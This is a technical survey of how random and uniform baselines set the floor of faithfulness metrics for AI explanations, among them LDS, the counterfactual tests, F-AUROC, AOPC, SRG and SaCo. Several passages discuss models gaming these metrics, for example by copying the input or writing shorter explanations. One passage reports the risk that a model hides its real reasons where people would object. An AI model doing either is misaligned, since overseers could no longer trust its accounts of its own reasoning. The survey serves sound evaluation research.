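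Neither the ContextCite paper nor the AT2 paper tests a uniform or random attribution, so the score that one would get in their evaluations is unknown. The ContextCite paper compares its method with leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and the similarity in meaning between a source and the response. The AT2 paper compares its method with average attention, gradients and linear models fitted separately to each example, as in ContextCite.

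The floor under coin flips can be estimated from an example in which a language model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and their effects on its log-odds were roughly additive. LDS uses probabilities, but it depends only on their order, which is the same as the order of the log-odds. If the other 96 sentences had no effect, a uniform attribution would score between 0.10 and 0.14, depending on how close in size the two effects were.

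A uniform attribution scores higher when the context has fewer sentences or when more of them matter. The next table uses the average number of sentences per context in the ContextCite paper's five datasets and assumes that four sentences matter equally and the rest don't matter at all. The scores are Pearson correlations, and LDS would be slightly lower.

| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Uniform attribution's score if four matter equally |
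|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail (news summaries) | 32.4 | 0.35 |
| MS MARCO (web search questions) | 36.0 | 0.33 |
| Hotpot QA (questions across several documents) | 42.0 | 0.31 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia articles) | 103.3 | 0.20 |
| TyDi QA (Wikipedia articles) | 165.8 | 0.16 |

Under coin flips, a method could get a higher LDS on news summaries than on Wikipedia articles merely because the news articles are shorter.

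This probably doesn't explain why ContextCite did better than its rivals. In an additive model, no attribution can gain more from the variation in size than a uniform one, and those with positive scores for every source gain the most. Attention weights and gradient norms are never negative, while most of ContextCite's weights are zero, so this variation would tend to favour the rivals. The floor may matter more when the sources are single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower LDS values for words and suggest this is partly because a statement can depend on many of them. A uniform attribution does better when effects are spread over many sources.

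Scores can still be undefined when the size varies. If the response hardly depends on the context, LASSO can set every weight to zero, and then every sum is zero whatever the size. This nearly happened in one of the printed examples, where Llama-3-8B answered a question about which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented. Only two sentences in the article received positive scores, 0.039 and 0.013, possibly because the model could answer without the article.

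Choosing which sources to delete by coin flip makes sense for training AT2, which maximises the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual log-odds over 32 deletions per example. If every deletion left the same number of sources, adding a constant to all the scores would not change this correlation, so AT2 could not learn whether the sources help or hurt on average. Training on sets of varying size and evaluating on sets of equal size would keep this benefit without raising the score of a uniform attribution.

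### Taking size out of the score

The simplest remedy is to give every set the same size, as Deng and colleagues and most other users of LDS do for training data. The baseline score for random attributions then returns to zero, but the uniform attribution has no score, so the evaluator must use a random attribution as the null. However, the result applies only to that removal size, and the score may differ at other sizes if the model is not additive.

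An evaluator who wants to use sets of several sizes can calculate the correlation within each size and average the results. This also works for Spearman, since each ranking includes only sets of equal size. However, the method needs enough sets of each size. With 98 sources, 100 coin-flip selections would produce only about eight sets of the most common size, 49, so it is better to choose a few sizes in advance and draw many sets of each.

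If the data already exist and the sizes vary, a partial correlation can control for size. The evaluator fits a straight line that predicts the summed attributions from $N$, fits another that predicts the removal effects from $N$, and correlates what the lines fail to predict. The same result comes from three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{AE\cdot N}=\frac{r_{AE}-r_{AN}\,r_{EN}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AN}^2)(1-r_{EN}^2)}}$$

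For the reversed attribution, $r_{AE}$ is 0.667 and the other two correlations are both 0.913, so the formula gives (0.667 − 0.833)/(1 − 0.833) = −1. The shuffle (3, 4, 1, 2) returns to 0.6, and the uniform attribution returns to 0/0. In an additive model with coin flips, the partial correlation always equals the Pearson correlation between attributions and single-feature effects. This is because the fitted line for $A$ has slope $\bar a$, so subtracting the line replaces each $a_i$ with $a_i-\bar a$, and the same happens to the effects.

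In real models, the effect of removing sentences may not grow in a straight line with the number removed. A response might stay likely as many sentences are removed and then become very unlikely. Subtracting a straight line then leaves some of the effect of size in the removal effects. This lowers the scores of good attributions, but over all possible sets it does not raise the floor, because what remains of the attributed sums averages zero at every size. Subtracting the average for each size, instead of a straight line, avoids lowering those scores.

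When the sets vary in size, measuring how much size matters takes almost no extra computation. The evaluator already has the model's output for every set, and the uniform attribution's score is the correlation between those outputs and the number of features that remain.

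## Setting the floor for explanations written in words

Language models can also explain their answers in sentences. These explanations don't come with scores, but an evaluator can give each input word a 1 if the explanation mentions it and a 0 if it doesn't. An explanation that mentions every input word, or none, is then a uniform attribution.

### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test (CT). The evaluator inserts a word or short phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the inserted text evidently mattered, so the new explanation should mention it. The test counts the explanation as unfaithful if it leaves the inserted text out.

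In one of their examples, a model was given a sentence about a man in a black suit and the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", meaning that the sentence neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. When the evaluator changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of "blue".

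The paper tried up to 16 insertions per input, using either random adjectives and adverbs or suggestions from a trained editor. For one small model on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the one above, random words changed the prediction for 39% of inputs, and the explanation left out the inserted word in 60% of those cases. The editor's suggestions changed the prediction for 57% of inputs, and the explanation left out the inserted text in 46% of those cases. The paper's "random baseline" refers to the random insertions, which are a way to choose test words, not a null explanation.

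We can calculate the CT scores of null explanations without an experiment. An explanation that mentions each word with probability $q$, regardless of the word's effect, passes with probability $q$. An explanation that repeats the whole input ($q = 1$) therefore always passes, and an empty one ($q = 0$) always fails. The CT has no single floor because an uninformed explanation's score equals its mention rate.

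Atanasova and colleagues warn that the CT is not a complete measure of faithfulness, but researchers still use it to compare methods. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, compares ways of producing explanations by their unfaithfulness rates on the CT. A method that only made explanations longer would probably lower this rate too.

### Correlating mentions with impact

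Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out that repeating the input games the CT. Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), also uses the insertions that make little difference. It works as follows:

1. Insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb.
2. Measure the impact on the model's predicted probabilities.
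3. Record whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. Over many insertions, compute the Pearson correlation between impact and mentions.

The measure of impact is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The impact is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the model goes from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in one e-SNLI example had an impact of 0.7, and the model's explanation mentioned the word. The CT would record only whether the top answer changed, so it would count a shift in one answer's probability from 49% to 51% but could miss a shift from 1% to 49%.

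The two tests can rank explanations very differently. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model, which gave its answer first and then its explanation:

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the CT | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the CT and the worst on the CCT. Siegel and colleagues found that explanations on ECQA mention most inserted words, whether or not they mattered, possibly because the explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question. The paper also lists random explanations in its results, with a CCT of 0.000. It gives no CT result for them because that would depend on how much of the input they repeat, ranging from 100% unfaithful for an empty explanation to 0% for a full copy.

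The highest possible CCT score is usually below 1, because an explanation either mentions a word or doesn't, while the word's impact varies continuously. The highest-scoring explanation mentions exactly the words whose impact exceeds some threshold. If impacts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this explanation would score about 0.87.

### What the proofs about gaming cover

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what it means to game a metric. A metric is α-gameable on a dataset if some model whose mentions are statistically independent of impact can reach an expected score of at least α in the limit of infinitely many examples. The largest such α is the best score that any null of this kind can reach, whereas a floor is the expected score of one stated null.

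The CT is 1-gameable on every dataset. The proof uses a hypothetical model that answers at random and repeats the input as its explanation. This model gets a perfect score even though its mentions contain no information about impact.

The CCT is at most 0-gameable. If mentions and impact are independent, their covariance is zero, so the sample correlation approaches zero with enough data. The shuffling argument for numerical attributions gives a slightly stronger result. If the examples are also independent and both quantities vary, the average sample correlation is exactly zero at any sample size.

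The same proof covers the phi-CCT, a simpler metric that Siegel and colleagues introduced in the 2025 paper. It replaces the continuous impact with 1 if the model's top answer changed and 0 if it didn't, so the evaluator doesn't need the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for proprietary models. Across the paper's experimental settings, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the CT explained only 9%.

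The proof in the appendix has a gap because it doesn't treat constant mentions separately. If a model repeats the whole input, which is exactly the strategy that games the CT, its mentions never vary and its correlation is 0/0, as for any uniform attribution. Assigning such a model a correlation of zero closes the gap.

A more important limit is that the CCT's zero is the floor only for explanations whose mentions are independent of impact. An explanation written without any knowledge of the model can score above it. Suppose that half the insertions in e-SNLI go into the hypothesis, where 10% of them change the answer, and half go into the other sentence, where only 2% do. An explanation that always copies only the hypothesis then has a phi-CCT of 0.17, because it mentions the insertions that are more likely to change the answer.

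### When few insertions change the answer

With a phi-CCT, we can treat the explanation as a classifier that tries to identify the influential insertions. Its true positive rate $t$ is the share of influential insertions that it mentions, which is also its score on the CT. Its false positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless insertions that it mentions. If there are $k$ influential insertions for every harmless one, then

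$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(kt+f)\,\big(k(1-t)+(1-f)\big)}}$$

The score is 0 whenever $t=f$ and both lie strictly between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes. The value of $k$ affects every score between these two endpoints, but not the endpoints themselves.

The next table compares two invented sets of explanations. The fuller set mentions 80% of influential insertions and 20% of harmless ones, while the concise set mentions 30% and 2%.

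| Influential to harmless insertions | Fuller explanations | Concise explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 1 to 70 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The score of the fuller explanations falls from 0.60 to 0.15, even though they separate influential words from harmless ones as well as before. They go from clearly better than the concise explanations to somewhat worse. With 100 influential and 10,000 harmless insertions, the fuller explanations mention 80 influential words and 2,000 harmless ones, so only 4% of their mentions are correct, compared with 13% for the concise ones, which mention 30 and 200. When influential insertions are rare, most of the penalty comes from mentioning harmless words, and writing shorter explanations is the easiest way to avoid it.

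In real evaluations, insertions often change very few answers. When Siegel and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed its answer. The model scored higher on both the CCT and the phi-CCT when the prompt asked for concise explanations than when it asked for comprehensive ones. This result partly reflects how rarely a random adjective changes the answer, so it is not enough to show that short explanations are more faithful. The share of insertions that change the answer depends mainly on how the evaluator chooses them, and the same explanations could rank differently under another choice.

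A phi-CCT of 0.2 on one dataset is thus hard to compare with a phi-CCT of 0.4 on another, even though random mentions score zero on average on both. Reporting $t$, $f$ and the share of influential insertions alongside the correlation would let readers make the comparison.

### F-AUROC

F-AUROC, the 2025 paper's other new metric, removes the dependence on $k$. The evaluator asks for explanations of several lengths and plots $t$ against $f$ for each. Never mentioning the insertion gives (0, 0) and always mentioning it gives (1, 1), so these two corners of the plot need no data. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary that joins the corners to the measured points.

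With one length, the area is

$$\text{F-AUROC}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

as long as $t$ is at least $f$. The fuller explanations in the table score 0.80 and the concise ones 0.64, at every ratio. If both came from one model under different length prompts, its F-AUROC would be 0.82.

Siegel and colleagues prove that F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable. If mentions are independent of impact, the measured points approach the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under that diagonal is 0.5. A model that repeats the whole input is at the (1, 1) corner and also scores 0.5, so constant mentions are not a problem for this metric.

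The value of 0.5 is also the lowest possible score, because the boundary always includes both corners. An explanation that mentions harmless words more often than influential ones still gets 0.5, although its phi-CCT would be negative. Chance can therefore raise a random explanation's score above 0.5 but never lower it below 0.5. With 20,000 insertions, of which 1.4% change the answer, an explanation that mentions half the words at random would average about 0.506 with one length prompt, and somewhat more with several. This small excess grows as the number of influential insertions falls. The difference $t-f$ would avoid the excess because it can be negative. It averages exactly zero for random mentions and equals zero for constant ones.

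### Larger models and higher scores

Siegel and colleagues applied these metrics to 75 models from 13 families, 41 of them trained to follow instructions and 34 not. They used e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with 20,000 insertions on each. Because random insertions often produce nonsense, they had a language model rate the altered sentences and kept only the most natural 5%. The instruction-following models received five versions of each prompt. Four asked for very concise, concise, comprehensive or very comprehensive explanations, and the fifth didn't specify a length.

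Larger models scored higher within each family, and scores on every metric rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks, with F-AUROC showing the strongest association. Since F-AUROC doesn't depend on how many insertions are influential, the trend can't be just a side effect of larger models changing their answers more or less often. But part of it may come from how well models follow instructions, because a model that adjusts the length of its explanations contributes more distinct points to the boundary, which can only increase the area.

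The paper also warns that the test could still be gamed, though not trivially. The test inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so a model could learn to report influential words of those two kinds and leave out others. It could also list words without giving any reasoning. If developers trained a model for both faithfulness and human approval, it might give faithful explanations except where people would object to the real reasons.

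### Training a model on the score

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models this way, using reinforcement learning. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, if only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, a model that never mentioned any would earn 98.6% of the maximum. They therefore balanced the data so that half the insertions were influential, which gives an average reward of 0.5 both for always mentioning the insertion and for never mentioning it. They state that these two strategies also have a correlation of zero, though strictly it is undefined.

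Before training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had phi-CCT scores near zero. After training, they reached 0.536 and 0.404 on random words, and 0.664 and 0.607 on hints such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. These figures come from balanced data, so they aren't comparable with the earlier study's. A score of 0.664 could come from mentioning 83% of influential insertions and 17% of harmless ones, but at the ratio of influential to harmless insertions found for Qwen 2.5 on ComVE, the same explanations would score about 0.20.

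Cheah and colleagues looked for two kinds of gaming. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which the paper describes as a risk-averse strategy. They did not copy significantly more of the prompt when they correctly mentioned an insertion. The researchers determined only once, before training, which insertions were influential. The models' decisions could have changed since then, so, as the paper acknowledges, some of the gain may come from decisions moving towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

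### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation can also score above zero because it is plausible. Siegel and colleagues note that if a task has one natural solution and the model is competent, an explanation that sounds right to people may match the model's reasons by coincidence. Random mentions don't help detect this, so the evaluator needs a null explanation that is just as plausible but written without access to the model.

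Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such a null, using a different metric. They object to random insertions because the words are often unimportant and the altered sentences can be incoherent. Instead, they took pairs of similar cases from real datasets, such as two patients who differ in age. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case and the tested model's answer to it, and guesses that model's answer to the second case. It guesses once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

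$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For Qwen3 32B, the explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, an NSG of 36%. All 18 models tested had a positive NSG, ranging from 11% to 37%. NSG rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable, which would limit how far the earlier study's trend extends.

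An NSG of zero means that the explanation is no more useful than having none, which is a low bar. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same case and the same answer. If the predictor learned only from the tested model's real reasons, these borrowed explanations should have been nearly useless. They were almost as good as the originals:

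| Family of the tested model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. But the advantage is only 2 to 4 percentage points, and borrowed explanations achieved about 90% of the gain. Some of that gain may come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they often predicted that the answer would change between the two cases when it stayed the same, and explanations reduced this error considerably. A borrowed explanation of the original answer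 could plausibly reduce it too.

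## Finding the floor of metrics where random attributions do not score zero

Many evaluations use deletion metrics instead of correlations. These metrics remove features in the order the attribution ranks them, most important first, and record how far the model's output falls. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. But removing features in any order usually lowers the output, so a random attribution also gets a positive score.

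In the toy model, removing one, two and three features in the correct order lowers the output by 4, 7 and 9, an average of 6.67. Removing them in the reverse order lowers it by 1, 3 and 6, an average of 3.33. With a random attribution, each removal lowers the output by 2.5 on average, so the expected falls are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the expected score is 5, three quarters of the best possible score.

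### The family of deletion metrics

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats most of these metrics as variations on pixel flipping, which masks the pixels of an image in order of importance. The variants differ in whether they add or remove features and whether they average the model's output or the drop in that output. This table gives their scores for the toy model over the same three steps.

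| Metric | What the evaluator does | Better score | Correct | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Removes the most important features first and averages the fall | Higher | 6.67 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Deletion curve | Does the same but averages the remaining output | Lower | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Insertion curve | Adds the most important features first to the reference input and averages the output | Higher | 6.67 | 5 | 3.33 |
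| Sufficiency | Keeps only the most important features and averages the fall | Lower | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 |

For text, AOPC is usually called comprehensiveness. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) calculates it by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the drops in predicted probability. These shares average 17.2%, so in an additive model a random attribution would score, on average, 17.2% of the drop from removing every word. If a sentiment classifier is certain about a review and gives even odds on an empty text, the floor would be about 0.09 for comprehensiveness and 0.41 for sufficiency, which keeps the top words and removes the rest.

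Real models can have much higher floors because their outputs may collapse early. Wu and colleagues show this for one bird photograph, using two real explanation methods and random scores. Under all three, the classifier's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were removed, and it stayed there. If the evaluator averages over ten steps, from 10% to 100% removed, the last eight steps alone contribute at least 0.72 to the AOPC, so only the first two can separate a good explanation from noise.

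### Why one floor does not fit every model

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with four small models, each with four inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1. One is the toy model divided by ten, with its features reordered. They searched every removal order for the lowest and highest AOPC, and the expected score of a random order is easy to calculate too. Their AOPC average includes the final step, in which every feature has been removed.

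| Model | Worst order | Random order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, effects 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Additive, effects 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 × ($x_1$ or $x_2$) + 0.3 × ($x_3$ or $x_4$) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 × ($x_1$ and $x_2$) + 0.3 × ($x_3$ and $x_4$) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

An AOPC of 0.65 is slightly better than random for both additive models. For the "and" model it is the worst possible score, and for the "or" model it is higher than any attribution can reach. The "or" model has a low floor because either input in a pair is enough to maintain the output, so removing the first one never lowers it. In the "and" model, removing one input eliminates the pair's entire contribution.

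The upper limit of AOPC also differs widely between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that it averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. They list eleven studies from leading venues that compared AOPC between models without accounting for this difference.

The floor also depends on the replacement values. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured the floor by removing patches of images in random order and averaging the probability of the original class. The result depended more on the replacement method than on the number of patches, their shape or the model. Filling the gaps with a generative model kept the probability high, while pasting in patches from other photographs made it drop quickly. Two networks with the same architecture had different floors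 for the same replacement values, because one had learned during training to ignore blank patches.

### Rescaling between random and best

Edin and colleagues correct for these differences by rescaling each score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. All models then have the same limits, but the random floor still varies. A random order gets 0.5 in any additive model, 0.33 in the "or" model and 0.67 in the "and" model. A normalised score of 0.5 could therefore be better than random, equal to it or worse, depending on the model.

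DecompX, the best of their eight attribution methods, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one film-review classifier and 0.44 for another. They suggest that current methods don't capture how the second classifier works. None of the eight methods was a random attribution, so it is unclear whether 0.44 is above the floor. It would be below the floor if the model were additive, but above it if the model behaved like the "or" example, which is plausible for reviews that repeat the same opinion in several phrases.

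Using the random score as the zero point solves this:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{random}}{\text{best}-\text{random}}$$

The correct attribution of the toy model then scores 1, random attributions average 0, and the reversed attribution scores −1. Negative scores are harder to compare between models, because the worst order gets −0.5 in the "or" model and −2 in the "and" model.

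The random score takes little compute to estimate. For a 100-word text, averaging 100 random orders takes about 10,000 runs of the model. Finding the best order is harder, since checking every order is feasible only for texts of up to about a dozen words. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up an order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. With five candidates, this takes about 50,000 runs for the same 100-word text, or roughly a minute for a small language model on one A100 chip. Five candidates were enough on most of their datasets, but models for news articles needed 1,000.

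Evaluators who only compare methods on one model can often skip the search. In Edin and colleagues' experiments, normalising changed the ranking of models considerably but barely changed the ranking of methods within a model. Subtracting the random score can't change the ranking of methods when every method is scored on the same examples. Dividing by the range can change it slightly, because examples with a small range get more weight.

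### Subtracting the opposite order

Blücher and colleagues avoid estimating the floor by running the test in both directions. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the average output when the least important features are removed first, minus the average output when the most important are removed first. For the toy model, the correct attribution has an SRG of 6.67 − 3.33 = 3.33, and the reversed attribution has an SRG of −3.33.

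A random attribution has an expected SRG of exactly zero for any model and any replacement values. Reversing a random order produces another random order, so the two averages that SRG subtracts have the same expected value.

Removing the least important features first creates the same inputs as adding the most important features first, but in reverse order. SRG is therefore the insertion score minus the deletion score, so readers can calculate it from published results that report both scores with the same reference input and steps.

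Blücher and colleagues tested SRG by ranking several attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 combinations of replacement method, patch count and model. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. SRG produced only seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. When the floor was low, random attributions consistently beat established methods in both removal orders.

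When images were divided into 25 patches, Shapley values had the highest SRG, at 0.47. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network, scored 0.35, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.23. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient scored only 0.05, little better than noise.

Picard and colleagues tested more methods and more replacement values and found that SRG did not entirely remove the disagreement. They also found that about 80% of the insertion score comes from images unlike those the model was trained on. SRG includes the insertion score, so it has the same weakness.

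SRG has a known floor, but its highest achievable score is unknown. Blücher and colleagues give its theoretical maximum as 1, but SRG can only approach this if a single patch decides the model's output. The toy model has a maximum of 0.33 when its output is scaled to 1. An SRG of zero can also occur when a good result and a bad one cancel. In the "or" model, removing $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_2$ in that order gives the lowest possible AOPC, and so does the opposite order. An attribution with this ranking does as badly as possible in one direction and as well as possible in the other, so its SRG is zero.

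Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, apply the same subtraction to other metrics. They reverse the order of the feature scores, so the lowest-scoring feature gets the highest score, then subtract the reversed attribution's grade from the original's. On two small datasets where they could check every possible order, this preserved the ranking of explanations better than subtracting the average of six random attributions. However, that advantage exists only if the evaluator draws new random attributions for each explanation. The floor is constant for a given model and input, so the evaluator can subtract the same random average from every method, which preserves the ranking exactly, even with one draw.

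A uniform attribution gives every feature the same value, so its deletion score depends on how the software breaks ties. If tied features keep their original order, the evaluator removes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ from the toy model, and the uniform attribution gets the perfect score of 6.67. Breaking ties at random brings its expected score back to 5.

### A correlation with a floor near 1

Monotonicity, as Chan and colleagues define it, is a Pearson correlation, but its floor is far from zero. The evaluator sorts the attributions from highest to lowest and removes the features one at a time in that order, without restoring them. The score is the correlation between the sorted attributions and the model's outputs just before each removal.

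For the correct attribution of the toy model, the sorted scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the outputs are 10, 6, 3 and 1, so the correlation is 0.989. The reversed attribution has the same sorted scores but outputs of 10, 9, 7 and 4, and its correlation is 0.976. Both correlations are positive because sorting puts the scores in falling order, cumulative removal makes the outputs fall too, and two falling lists always have a positive correlation.

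Over all 24 orders of the toy attribution, monotonicity ranges from 0.959 to 0.993, with an average of 0.978. The attribution (3, 4, 2, 1), which swaps the two most important features, scores 0.993, higher than the correct attribution, because its outputs lie closer to a straight line. The correct attribution still beats 18 of the other 23 orders, so a metric with a high floor can have some diagnosticity. But the reversed order scores 0.976, and a reader who saw only that score would be unlikely to guess that the features were in reverse.

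Chan and colleagues also define CORR, a metric whose formula removes one word at a time from the full text, which makes it the faithfulness estimate under another name. Its floor is zero, and the reversed attribution gets −1. A paper that reports "correlation with the output" should therefore say whether each removal starts from the full input.

An attribution passes another metric, monotonicity, if the output rises every time the evaluator adds a feature, from the least important to the most. Every attribution of the toy model passes, because adding any feature raises the output. With image classifiers, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) found in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* that almost every explanation failed, so they instead reported the share of steps at which the output rose. On this version, a fixed blob in the centre of the image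 ranked best on one dataset and worst on another.

### SaCo

Wu and colleagues designed SaCo, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, to avoid cumulative removal. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by attributed score and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots \geq s_K$.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the rest of the image intact, and record the fall in the predicted class's probability, $\Delta_i$.
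4. For every pair of groups with $i<j$, add $s_i-s_j$ if $\Delta_i \geq \Delta_j$ and subtract it otherwise.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

In symbols,

$$\text{SaCo}=\frac{\sum_{i<j} g_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad g_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if }\Delta_i\geq\Delta_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. With one toy feature per group, the correct attribution scores 1 and the reversed one scores −1. For the shuffled attribution (3, 4, 1, 2), the pairwise differences add up to 10. Two pairs, each with a difference of 1, are in the wrong order, so the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

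SaCo's floor is zero only if no two groups have the same effect. In that case, either group in a pair is equally likely to have the larger effect. Step 4 counts a tie as a success, so the floor equals the probability that two groups tie.

Counting ties as successes raises the floor from 0 to 1/3 in the toy model with two groups of two features. There are six ways to choose the higher-scoring pair. Two of them separate $x_1$ and $x_4$ from $x_2$ and $x_3$. Each pair has an effect of 5, so both choices are ties and count as successes. Of the other four, two succeed and two fail, so the average score is $(4 - 2)/6 = 1/3$. If a model ignored its input, every attribution with unequal group totals would score 1. Ties should be rare with photographs, but they could occur if a classifier is so confident that removing a group doesn't change the rounded probability. Counting ties as zero in step 4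 returns the floor to 0.

A uniform attribution has no SaCo score. All its groups have the same total, so every difference is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

When Wu and colleagues tested three image models on three datasets in 2024, SaCo gave random attributions scores near zero throughout. On the four cumulative metrics, random attributions beat some recent methods, including Partial LRP and Transformer Attribution. Results on those metrics also depended heavily on the order of removal, with Integrated Gradients the best method on the three that remove the most important pixels first and the worst on the one that removes the least important first.

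These are some of the SaCo scores for ImageNet, averaged over the three models:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM (attention weights and gradients from all layers) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| ATTCAT (another attention-based method) | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

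LRP scored about the same as noise at every setting. The other methods' scores depended on the number of groups. Partial LRP scored higher than ATTCAT with five groups but lower with ten or twenty, even though the floor was zero throughout. SaCo scores should therefore be reported with the number of groups used.

LRP's near-zero result is also hard to reconcile with its SRG of 0.35 in Blücher and colleagues' experiments, where only Shapley values scored higher. Wu and colleagues tested transformers, while Blücher and colleagues tested a convolutional network. The two studies also used different metrics, so the results don't show which difference explains the discrepancy.

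### Model-randomisation tests

A null can get a perfect score on some tests of explanations that don't measure faithfulness directly. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed one that is now very common. The evaluator replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the attribution at each stage. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. Many papers have gone further and ranked methods by how much their attributions change.

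Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise does extremely well in such a ranking. The usual measure of change is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

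Here $\mu$ is a patch's average, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Lower similarity counts as better. If an attribution consists of fresh random numbers each time, the expected covariance is zero and the second fraction is close to zero. Binder and colleagues show that if the averages are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero.

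In the toy model, too, replacing the four weights with random ones produces removal effects unrelated to the old ones. The correct attributions before and after therefore have an average correlation of zero, the same as two random attributions, so the test can't distinguish correct attributions from random ones.

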